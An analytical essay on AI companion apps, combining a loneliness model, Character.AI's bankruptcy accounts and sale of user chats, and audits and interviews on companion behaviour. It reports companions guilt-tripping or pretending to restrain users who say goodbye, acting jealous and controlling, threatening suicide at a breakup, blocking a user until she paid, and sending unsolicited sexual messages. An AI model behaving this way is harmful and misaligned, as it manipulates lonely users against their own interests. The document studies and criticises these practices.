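Suppose a man would like five more hours of human company a week than he gets. Call this gap G₀ = 5. He fills a share a = 0.8 of whatever gap he currently has with an AI companion, so he starts with four hours a week. Each hour with the app displaces d = 0.5 hours of human contact the next week, perhaps because he answers a friend's message late or turns down an invitation. In the second week he therefore lacks 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 hours of company, and he spends 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 hours with the app. From one week to the next, the gap follows the rule

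Gₜ₊₁ = G₀ + adGₜ

This is the loop that critics describe, and the increases get smaller each week. The gap levels off at G₀/(1 − ad), which is 5/0.6 or 8.33 hours, and by then he uses the app for 6.67 hours a week.

Whether he is worse off depends on how much relief the app gives him. Let q be the number of hours of human company that would relieve his loneliness as much as one hour with the app. If q is 0.6, an hour with the app relieves it as much as 36 minutes with a friend. The gap he feels is G × (1 − aq). The table shows his situation at two levels of relief.

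| Week | Gap in human company (hours) | Hours with the app | Felt gap if q = 0.6 | Felt gap if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.60 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 5.60 | 3.64 | 5.32 |
| 3 | 7.80 | 6.24 | 4.06 | 5.93 |
| Long run | 8.33 | 6.67 | 4.33 | 6.33 |

At q = 0.6 he ends up less lonely than he began, with a felt gap of 4.33 hours instead of 5, but more isolated, since he sees people for 3.33 fewer hours a week. At q = 0.3 he ends up both more isolated and lonelier.

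In the long run his felt gap is G₀(1 − aq)/(1 − ad), and without the app it would be G₀. The app makes the gap smaller exactly when q is greater than d, meaning that an hour with the app relieves more loneliness than the human contact it displaces would have. The share a doesn't appear in this condition, so heavier use makes his gain or loss bigger but doesn't determine which it is. This holds only if ad is below 1. Otherwise the gap keeps growing until he has no human contact left to lose.

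His long-run use, aG₀/(1 − ad), rises with d but does not depend on q. The company's usage records would therefore be identical for the man who gains and the man who loses, with both going from 4 hours a week to 6.67. Evidence that people use the app more and see their friends less can support a claim of growing dependence, but showing net harm requires comparing how lonely users are with how lonely they would have been without the app.

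Even at q = 0.3, the app helps in the first week, and the harm appears only in the second week. An app can therefore bring short-term relief and still cause long-term harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that AI companions relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. However, a year-long survey by Folk and Dunn, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, links increases in chatbot use to more loneliness later.

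Stopping is hard for a similar reason. If the man with q = 0.3 deletes the app, his felt gap rises from 6.33 hours to 8.33 in the first week, because his friends have not yet come back. It falls to 5 only in the second week. If he judged the app by a few days without it, he would conclude that he needed it.

### What the illustration leaves out

Real friends take longer than a week to come back, and some never do. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose abilities they leave to AI. It is not about companionship, but its model, unlike the illustration, includes a point beyond which recovery becomes extremely slow because the person has so little skill left to build on. If social skills work like this, two users with the same habits could have very different prospects depending on how long they had had those habits.

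An app could also reduce the demand for itself. If conversation with it improves a user's social skills, as it did for the autistic adults who practised with Noora, d is negative. At d = −0.25, the gap shrinks from 5 hours to 4.17 and use falls from 4 hours to 3.33. Such deliberate practice seems to be rare among people in AI relationships. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community, found that 0.1% described using AI as practice for relationships and 1.1% said that it had replaced human ones. The second figure may be too low, because people rarely report that they have gradually stopped seeing their friends.

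Both d and q can change over time. Users may get used to the app, so that the same hour comforts them less. A man whose q fell from 0.6 to 0.3 would begin as a satisfied customer and end up lonelier than when he started, without changing his habits. Displacement may also grow. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that companions who ask for nothing may make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. One woman's conversations with her AI companion made talking to her boyfriend less appealing. Another participant had come to care less about finding a human partner. In the illustration, this would count as an improvement because wanting less company narrows the gap as much as having more does, although her friends might not see it that way.

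The illustration also assumes that the man's use of the app affects no one else. Suppose instead that he and a friend both use it, and that the time each loses is time they would have spent together. Each now loses company through the other's use as well as his own, and they gain only if q is greater than 2d. If d is 0.5, an hour with the app would have to be worth more than an hour with a person. At q = 0.6, each ends up with a felt gap of 13 hours. If only one of them gave up the app, he would feel worse for two weeks and then better, as his gap settled at 8.33 hours. His gap would return to 5 hours only if his friend gave up the app too.

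Above all, the effects of AI companions vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use, according to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026). By the logic of the illustration, someone who sees nobody has no contact to displace, so even slight relief is a gain. In practice, isolated users may not fare so well. Stanford researchers found lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with small networks still have some contact to displace, however, and each missed call may matter more to someone with two friends than to someone with ten.

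Averages can hide such differences. Suppose q is 0.5 for everyone, while d is 0.2 for half the users and 0.8 for the other half. The average d is 0.5, and a user with that value would see no change in their felt gap. But the felt gap falls to 3.57 hours in the first half and rises to 8.33 in the second, so the group as a whole ends up lonelier. The second half also uses the app for 11.1 hours a week, compared with 4.8 for the first. If the company charged by the hour, 70% of its revenue would come from the customers it had made lonelier, whereas with a flat monthly fee it would earn the same from both halves.

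## What company accounts and prices show

Hardly any company charges for companionship by the hour, but some charge in ways that come close. What customers pay for therefore partly determines whether a seller gains when they become dependent, and outsiders can check prices more easily than motives.

### What Replika sells

Eugenia Kuyda launched Replika in 2017 through her company, Luka. Luka advertises the app as "the AI companion who cares" and promises that it is "always here to listen and talk". That offer will appeal most to people who have nobody to listen to them, so Replika is a clear case of the second premise, that firms sell simulated relationships as a remedy.

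Ordinary conversation with a Replika companion is free. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, from a firm that researches private companies for investors, notes that Replika's help pages present the subscription as the way to unlock voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes, so users pay if they want a partner rather than a friend. Someone who has grown fond of the free version is the obvious customer for the paid one. In January 2025 three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika prompted users to upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged points in a conversation. That is an allegation, but the pricing would give Luka, Replika's maker, a reason to do it.

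Kuyda has warned about this kind of incentive herself. In a 2024 TED talk, she described AI companions as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies ever made. She argued that companions designed to maximise engagement would draw people away from one another, and that developers should aim for human flourishing instead. Her warning is worth taking seriously because she knows the business, but it also suits her company, Luka, which relies on subscriptions and competes with apps that sell advertising. Flourishing is also much harder to measure than time spent in an app. Luka is privately held and does not publish accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rewards flourishing or time spent.

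### Character.AI's accounts

Outsiders know far more about Character.AI because its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under this American procedure, an insolvent company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Colin Adams, the chief executive, set out the company's finances in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

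Adams put the audience at about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. Subscriptions brought in $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. The company started selling advertising in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that month was $5.3 million, the highest the company ever reached, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

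Most of the cost figures come from 404 Media's report on the declaration, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, after moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. It spent another $19.7 million on salaries and benefits over those eight months.

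Character.ai partly blamed legal costs for its bankruptcy, but it also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Computing alone cost $7 million a month, more than the company took in during its best month, which supports this claim.

Adams had reasons to present the company as needing a quick sale. He is also a senior managing director at the firm the company proposed as its financial adviser, and Disney, which was bidding for some of the assets, had already hired his predecessor. But he was under oath, and understating revenue was unlikely to attract buyers. The size of the audience is less certain. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in a notice to the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Either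 the audience had shrunk or Adams and the attorneys general were counting users differently. The company had also stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, a change it began in October 2025, and Adams did not say whether his averages came from before or after that change.

Character.AI fits the second premise less well than Replika does. In court papers the company called itself an "entertainment platform", and many people do use it for fiction and games. But some users treated its characters as friends or therapists, and the company earned as much advertising revenue from an hour users spent confiding in a character as from an hour they spent on adventure stories.

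### The sale, and the chats that go with it

Disney made the opening offer, $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. That deal would not have kept the app running. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it would wind the app down unless someone bid to continue it.

On 14 November the company named an opening bidder for the app itself, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

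Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to the company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International (2026) reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* that the cash part was $24.7 million. Disney gets its licence for the original $20 million. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

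User accounts and chat histories go to the buyer along with the app. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for any transfer of user data. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November included promises from the seller about consent, age checks and minors. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that those promises expire when the sale closes, and that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for afterwards. The contract also called for a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations.

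On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. By their count, it covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged, and chats in which people confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying that nobody's privacy in his state "should be for sale".

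The company has since partly backed down, announcing with the auction result that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. It also denied that the deal was a sale of data, arguing that Smirks and Pangs plans to run the platform and users will need their histories to continue. That is a fair point about adults who want to keep their characters, but they could keep them under a contract that included privacy duties. Transferring the histories also does nothing for people who left years ago and forgot to delete their accounts.

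Users had little say in the sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company told the court it did not regard its roughly 163 million past and present users as creditors entitled to notice, and that even emailing them would cost too much. It planned to inform them through its blog and app. Lange objected to companies keeping the power to rewrite one side of a relationship, and Character.ai is selling that power to a buyer its users don't know.

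Muldoon and Parke claim that dependent users are a more valuable source of data, which is plausible because people who confide more provide more data. But the winning price in the sale covers the brand, the software, the models and the accounts together, and nobody has published a separate value for the chats. The price is about six months of revenue, and the business spends well over twice what it earns, so the buyer presumably expects to cut costs sharply or to earn more from each user.

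### What a heavy user is worth

The third premise depends on whether an attached user who talks for hours brings in more, after costs, than one who chats occasionally. A company can lose money on every user and still lose less on the dependent ones, so its bankruptcy doesn't refute the premise.

Computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS points out in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Adams's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per hour. Twelve million monthly users at two hours a day would make about 720 million hours a month. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handled over a billion queries a day, which would be some 42 messages an hour, a believable pace for a chat. Spread over 720 million hours, the $7 million computing bill comes to about one cent an hour, and August's advertising revenue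 to about 0.35 cents. On average, then, an hour with the app cost nearly three times what it earned from advertising. If many monthly users skip days, both hourly figures are too low, but the ratio between them stays the same.

The table applies these rates to a light user, who spends 10 hours a month with the app, and a heavy user, who spends 60 hours, the average that Adams reported. The subscriber pays $9.99 a month, Character.AI's listed price, and sees no advertisements. The company introduced in-app purchases in early 2026 but did not report revenue from them separately, so the 5 cents an hour is an invented figure. The calculation excludes salaries, legal bills and app-store commissions.

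| How the company charges | Monthly margin at 10 hours | Monthly margin at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $9.99 | $9.89 | $9.39 |
| Advertising, at 2026 computing costs | −$0.07 | −$0.39 |
| Advertising, if computing cost a quarter as much | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| In-app purchases of 5 cents an hour | $0.40 | $2.40 |

Under a flat subscription, the heavy user is worth 50 cents a month less than the light user. That is a weak reason to discourage long conversations, and it disappears if heavy users stay subscribed for longer. A light user who cancels after three months yields about $30, while a heavy user who stays for a year yields about $113. The most profitable customer would pay for years and seldom log in. So a flat fee rewards the company for keeping subscribers, regardless of why they stay.

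Advertising supports the third premise less than critics might expect, at least at 2026 costs. A heavy free user brought Character.AI six times as much advertising revenue as a light one but lost it more money overall. If the company had cared only about that month's accounts, it would have wanted its free users to talk less.

It had two reasons not to. One was that free users can become subscribers. Sacra describes Character.AI's model as free chat that turns its heaviest users into paying ones. August's subscription revenue implies about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or one user in 43. About one in 25 would have had to subscribe for 60-hour users to pay for their own computing. The company was therefore giving away a great deal of conversation in the hope of forming habits that people would later pay for, but too few people subscribed.

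The other reason was that the gap was closing. Computing costs had halved since 2024, while advertising revenue had grown fivefold in just over a year. If computing became four times cheaper and advertising rates held, every extra hour would make money, as the third row of the table shows. *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement*, a case study by Liftoff, one of the company's advertising suppliers, states that the aim is to "allow revenue to scale with engagement rather than ad load". This is harmless in that it means fewer interruptions per hour, but it also means that growth has to come from more hours.

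In-app purchases create the clearest incentive if spending rises in step with time spent, because the heavy user in the table is then worth six times as much as the light one. Spending may not rise that way. August's subscription and advertising revenue add up to the full $5.3 million total, so either purchases brought in very little or the company counted them under one of the other headings.

Character.AI's history suggests that financial trouble strengthens these incentives. The company relied on flat subscriptions while investors covered its losses, but when it ran short of money, it turned to revenue that grows with use. The third premise therefore describes the company better in 2026 than in 2024. But its accounts support only the claim that a company can profit from dependence, not that most of its revenue comes from it.

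Investors' figures are weaker evidence than these filings. A $150 million funding round in 2023 valued Character.AI at $1 billion, based on expected growth. The two winning bids in December 2026 totalled about 5% of that valuation. Sacra estimates that Chai, a rival app, makes about $40 million a year from over 10 million users, partly by running smaller models. If that is right, Chai earns about 33 cents per user each month, less than the 44 cents Character.AI earned, and its advantage is cheaper computing. That would mean companion apps can cover their costs, though Sacra's figure is an estimate of revenue and doesn't show audited profit.

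### When someone else pays

The New York State Office for the Aging has been giving ElliQ robots to older residents since 2022. The state, rather than the resident, pays the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics. A resident may become fond of the robot, but the official who decides whether to renew the contract has no such attachment.

If an agency pays a flat fee for each resident, longer conversations cost the robot's manufacturer slightly more, and it earns more by keeping the contract. But an agency can ask for evidence that an individual subscriber could never collect. It could compare residents who have the robot with others on a waiting list, or pay part of the fee only if residents see more of other people. With that kind of conditional fee, the manufacturer would lose money by encouraging someone to stay in with the robot.

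Public buyers do not always ask for such things. In 2023 the New York office reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users, without a comparison group, and also cited their more than 30 daily interactions with the robot as a sign of success. If officials treat frequent use as proof of benefit, the manufacturer has the same reason to pursue engagement as an app that sells advertising. Agencies also have budgets to protect, so a robot that costs less than a weekly visit from a care worker may look like good value even to officials who know that the resident would prefer the visit. When the buyer is not the user, the seller loses its hold over the person who pays, but the user depends on that person to choose well.

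### Can the market correct itself?

Defenders of the apps would say that customers already do much of what a careful agency would do, because a companion that makes people miserable should get bad reviews and lose subscribers to a better one.

Character.AI's collapse offers some support for this. It had faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and legal and regulatory trouble put off the investors it needed. Many employees left because they doubted that it would survive. Its paying customers, though, do not seem to have left in large numbers. Subscription revenue was at its highest in August 2026, long after the worst publicity. The company credited increased marketing, and some unhappy customers may have left while others joined. The pressure on the company came mostly from courts, regulators and investors. Much of it concerned children, whereas an adult who slowly loses touch with friends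 is unlikely to sue.

Churn, the rate at which customers leave, is an even less reliable guide. A company with high churn probably has a poor product, but low churn could reflect dependence as easily as satisfaction.

Competition works best on qualities that customers notice quickly. New users can compare how warm two companions seem, how well they remember a conversation and how much they cost, but not how lonely each app would leave them after a year. A developer with a better product could pay for an independent trial and advertise the result, as drug companies do, but nothing obliges its rivals to do the same. Without such trials, companies have more to gain from a companion that people like at once, and some also try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

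Competition may also favour the wrong owners. Koebler argues that Character.AI's costs are typical of the industry, and that its larger rivals survive because they can keep raising money or, like Meta and Google, cover the losses with advertising revenue from their other businesses. If that continues, companies that depend on subscriptions could lose out to companies whose main business is selling people's attention.

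## What audits and user interviews show

A fair number of people say goodbye to a chatbot, even though they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common parting phrases. They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the very long ones did. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

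### How apps answer a goodbye

To find out what apps do with that chance, De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular ones. The goodbyes were scripted, although the paper's abstract describes them as real. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a parting line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting a new account or conversation each time, and two people classified the replies.

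The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, although the abstract gives 43%. None of Flourish's 200 replies were manipulative, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it carried no advertising and sold no premium features. The other five all sold extras. This difference fits the third premise, that sellers earn more when users stay dependent, but the pattern among those five is less clear. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of manipulation among them, while Replika carried none and manipulated users more than twice as often. Flourish also differs from the others in its purpose and its single wellness persona, so the comparison can't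 show that its way of making money explains its good behaviour.

### Do the tactics work?

De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults each chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, not knowing that they would receive a small bonus for staying. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these lines or a neutral goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

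| Tactic | Line in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time in the chat after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt by neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
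| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraining the user | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

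All five tactics kept people in the chat longer, and the hint worked best. The increase of up to 14 times reported in the abstract refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60. Time in the chat rose by 82 seconds. At the advertising rate that Character.AI's accounts imply for August 2026, the company would earn less than a hundredth of a cent from that extra time. The tactic would be worth using only if it also brought people back the next day or made them more likely to subscribe, and the experiment didn't measure either effect.

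Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Enjoyment did not explain why any of them stayed. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint. Anger explained why people who received the other lines wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, so some of them were probably just telling Jessie off before leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in 75.4% of these the person said again that they were leaving. Many stayed polite, including one participant whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, who suggested meeting again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

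In a third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. People evidently don't need to be attached to a companion for the hint to work, and they would probably also listen to a stranger who said "one more thing", so the result is weak evidence about dependence.

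The hint is still manipulative when there is nothing in particular to tell. A summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they suspect a motive, so they have some defence against it. But they rarely seem to hold the hint against the app. In the last column of the table, begging and restraint make people want to quit, while the hint scores no worse than an ordinary goodbye. Competition might therefore get rid of companions that try to restrain people but leave the hint, which is more effective, in place.

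### Points, levels and paywalls

A language model writes the goodbyes, but people at the company decide what the screens show and what costs money. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined these decisions in five apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose the most-used apps that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise a character. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script in each app to create an account, explore the free version, pay for a subscription and cancel it. Two team members independently annotated the recordings of each app's free and paid stages.

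They found 276 "dark patterns", ranging from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. They define a dark pattern as an interface that benefits its designer at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Many could appear in any shopping app, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat, which is annoying but unlikely to make anyone dependent.

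Other designs use the relationship directly. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" towards the next level. Paradot also tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they try to view those memories. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys it something. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on the page that sells subscriptions.

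Language-learning apps also use points and daily rewards, and few people object, because a learner who practises every day usually improves. A companion's relationship level only measures how much someone has used the companion. A lonely person can reach the top level without becoming less lonely, so it is unclear how the points help the user. The paywall on memories seems worse, because the app tells people that someone remembers them and then charges them to see what it remembers.

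The audit covered only a new user's first days, and it did not test whether levels or daily rewards keep people from leaving. The annotators also disagreed about 12% of the patterns that did not fit an existing category, often because they couldn't decide whether something was manipulation or just marketing. Users like some of what worried the auditors. Rauh and colleagues searched almost 14,000 app-store reviews and found more praise than complaints about how human the characters seemed.

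### Sexual content that users did not ask for

Rauh and colleagues also noted 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content, 24 of them in Linky and none in Replika. Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised characters on their opening screens. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. The test account belonged to a man who wanted to talk to women, which may have influenced what he saw, but the erotic content began before he stated a preference.

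Replika's clean result contrasts with *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews that found about 800 complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the app. One reviewer said it had started talking dirty "on the second day at lvl 4". Another 23 complaints concerned role-play, which in some cases involved minors. In 317 of the reviews (39.6%), the complaint was too vague to classify. Replika may have improved since people wrote these reviews, or the auditors may not have used it for long enough to see the problem. Eight hundred complaints is also few for an app with some 2.5 million users, although most people who have a bad experience never write a review.

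Unsolicited sexual messages are wrong whether or not they keep people using an app. They probably retain some users and repel others. Replika sells its relationship modes to users who want romance, so an unprompted advance might encourage some of them to pay, but the reviewers who complained clearly did not welcome it.

### Jealous companions

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had started a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study does not rely only on what participants remembered.

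Several AI companions asked users to look after them. When one woman said good morning, her AI partner would ask repeatedly whether she really loved him, and would not accept her answer when she said yes. A man told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he asked what was worrying it.

Some companions reacted badly when users had plans with other people. A woman on Character.AI mentioned her boyfriend, and the companion asked why she had another man. She started calling him her "boy best friend" in the chat, and it reacted slightly better. But when she later went to his city, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with him, including one that read "I could be better." Another woman told her companion that she was putting on a dress for a party, and it ordered her to change.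 When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She did leave, but is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

When a Replika user said she would rather go out and talk to people, the chatbot replied that this might be good for her, but added, "until then, you always have me." A man with family problems paid $40 for an AI companion and thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health.

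When one woman argued with her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO, it would block her, and she had to win it back. Making up quickly used up her free messages for the day, and after that she had to pay. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a company profited from distress its own product caused, though it doesn't show that the company planned the arguments.

Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants by approaching people who had posted about their AI relationships online, and participants chose which chats to share. People with dramatic stories are more likely to post about them. The interviews therefore show that companions sometimes behave like jealous partners, but not how often they do.

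### Did anyone intend this?

The companion that threatened suicide was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book. The threat was therefore probably not corporate strategy, although the platform allowed it. Even when a company writes the character, its clinging may come from the model's training. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, in which lovers seldom part cheerfully. Further training on what users approve of could reinforce the habit if users prefer replies that make them feel they matter. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the lines in their audit came from developers' instructions, optimisation of the models or a side effect of training.

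Two details suggest that much of it is unplanned. The companion that expressed worry about losing a tired student ran on ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant of the kind that Muldoon and Parke left out of their theory. The apps in the audit also used "leaving already?" lines twice as often as hints, although hints kept people in the conversation more than twice as long and put nobody off. A company that had tested its goodbyes for engagement would probably have noticed the difference. However, the experiments used only one line per tactic, and real users may respond differently from strangers paid to take part.

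Companies can't rely on this excuse for long. Flourish avoided the problem, and in a test dialogue in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of safety over multi-turn conversations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite let the user leave without pressure. A company that has read the audit and keeps its clingy companion unchanged has chosen that behavior, even if it never wrote the clingy lines itself. A company could also end up with clingier models by keeping whichever version keeps users longest.

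Points and paywalls are more clearly intentional, because somebody had to decide that intimacy would unlock at a higher level and write the code for it. But nobody has tested the effects of these interface features. The effects are best known for how the apps handle goodbyes, where the evidence of intent is weakest.

### What makes leaving costly

Users can find it hard to leave an AI companion even when it doesn't plead with them to stay. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to concern teenagers' use of AI companions. They inferred the writers' ages with a language model, which was about 91% accurate in a test on 1,000 posts.

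Attachment changed how some of these users thought about the subscription price. One kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another considered spending money they did not really have to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions. Both were drawn to a particular companion that no other company sells.

Stored memories also make it harder to leave. Users put a lot of work into writing biographies for their companions, correcting details the software forgot and reminding it of things they had been through together, and they would lose that work by leaving. Some copied old conversations into a new account to carry on with the same characters. But one user said that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion, because its manner depends on the model as well as the history. In Becker and Murphy's terms, part of the user's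 stock of past use is stored on the company's servers.

The company also sets the rules for the chat history. One user meant only to hide a conversation but found most of their older chats gone. Another feared that the service was keeping data even with the history turned off. People can therefore lose chats they value without being able to erase those they regret. Character.AI's users have since learned that their chats can be sold.

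Memory is also one of the best things about a companion, because talking to something that forgets everything overnight is tiresome. The problem is tying that memory to one seller. A right to export, correct or delete conversations would make leaving easier without making the product worse for satisfied users. It would not be a full solution if the new companion still seemed like a stranger.

These posts are weak evidence of how common such troubles are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for terms linked to attachment and overuse, and they told the model that selected quotations to prioritize dependence and distress. Teenagers who used a companion for a month, got bored and deleted it would rarely appear in the data.

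### Staying for comfort and staying out of duty

De Freitas separates attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, from caregiving, which leads them to offer comfort when someone else seems upset. These cases tend to mix the two. A favourite film star may inspire attachment but never asks a particular fan for help, whereas pets and people do, and so have some toys. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces AI companions back to the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that needed regular attention from its owner. An AI companion can both give comfort and appear to need it, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone.

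De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially open to a companion that seems to need them. When her husband died, the widow lost someone to look after as well as someone who looked after her. She subscribed to her evening companion for comfort. If it started to sound hurt whenever she went to see her sister, she might stay at home out of kindness, and the company would gain from a sense of duty that its product had created.

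The interviews and posts suggest that people feel such duties. One teenage user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew was not real. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance came to think he might need company more than she did.

The experiments offer less support for the caregiving motive. Of the five lines tested, "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people chatting for the shortest time, and guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter much, since people seldom feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes earlier. That explanation is reasonable, but it means nobody has yet tested the motive on people who have known their companion for a year, when it should be strongest.

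De Freitas makes two predictions that would test this idea. If researchers deepen people's attachment to a companion, its displays of distress should become better at keeping them from leaving. And users who feel responsible for their companion should withdraw more from other people, even after allowing for how much comfort they get from it. If the second prediction is right, hours of use would be a poor measure of how much a companion displaces other relationships. The widow could have time to ring her sister but not do it because she had spent the evening reassuring the app.

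The distinction also matters for design. A company could remove guilt, pretended distress and imaginary restraint while keeping the patience, warmth and constant availability that people subscribe for, and users would lose very little. Dependence that comes from comfort would be much harder to remove, because comfort is what the company sells. A companion that wished the widow a pleasant evening with her sister could still be painful to give up. A trial cited by Rauh and colleagues found that AI built to seek a relationship increases separation distress.

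## Trials that give people an AI companion

People who download a companion app are often lonelier than others before they start, so loneliness among users is weak evidence of what the app does to them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who uses a chatbot. Since 2023 several teams have done so, for periods from 15 minutes to five weeks. Their trials are the fairest tests so far of the fourth premise, that use increases the need or the dependence.

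### Relief within minutes

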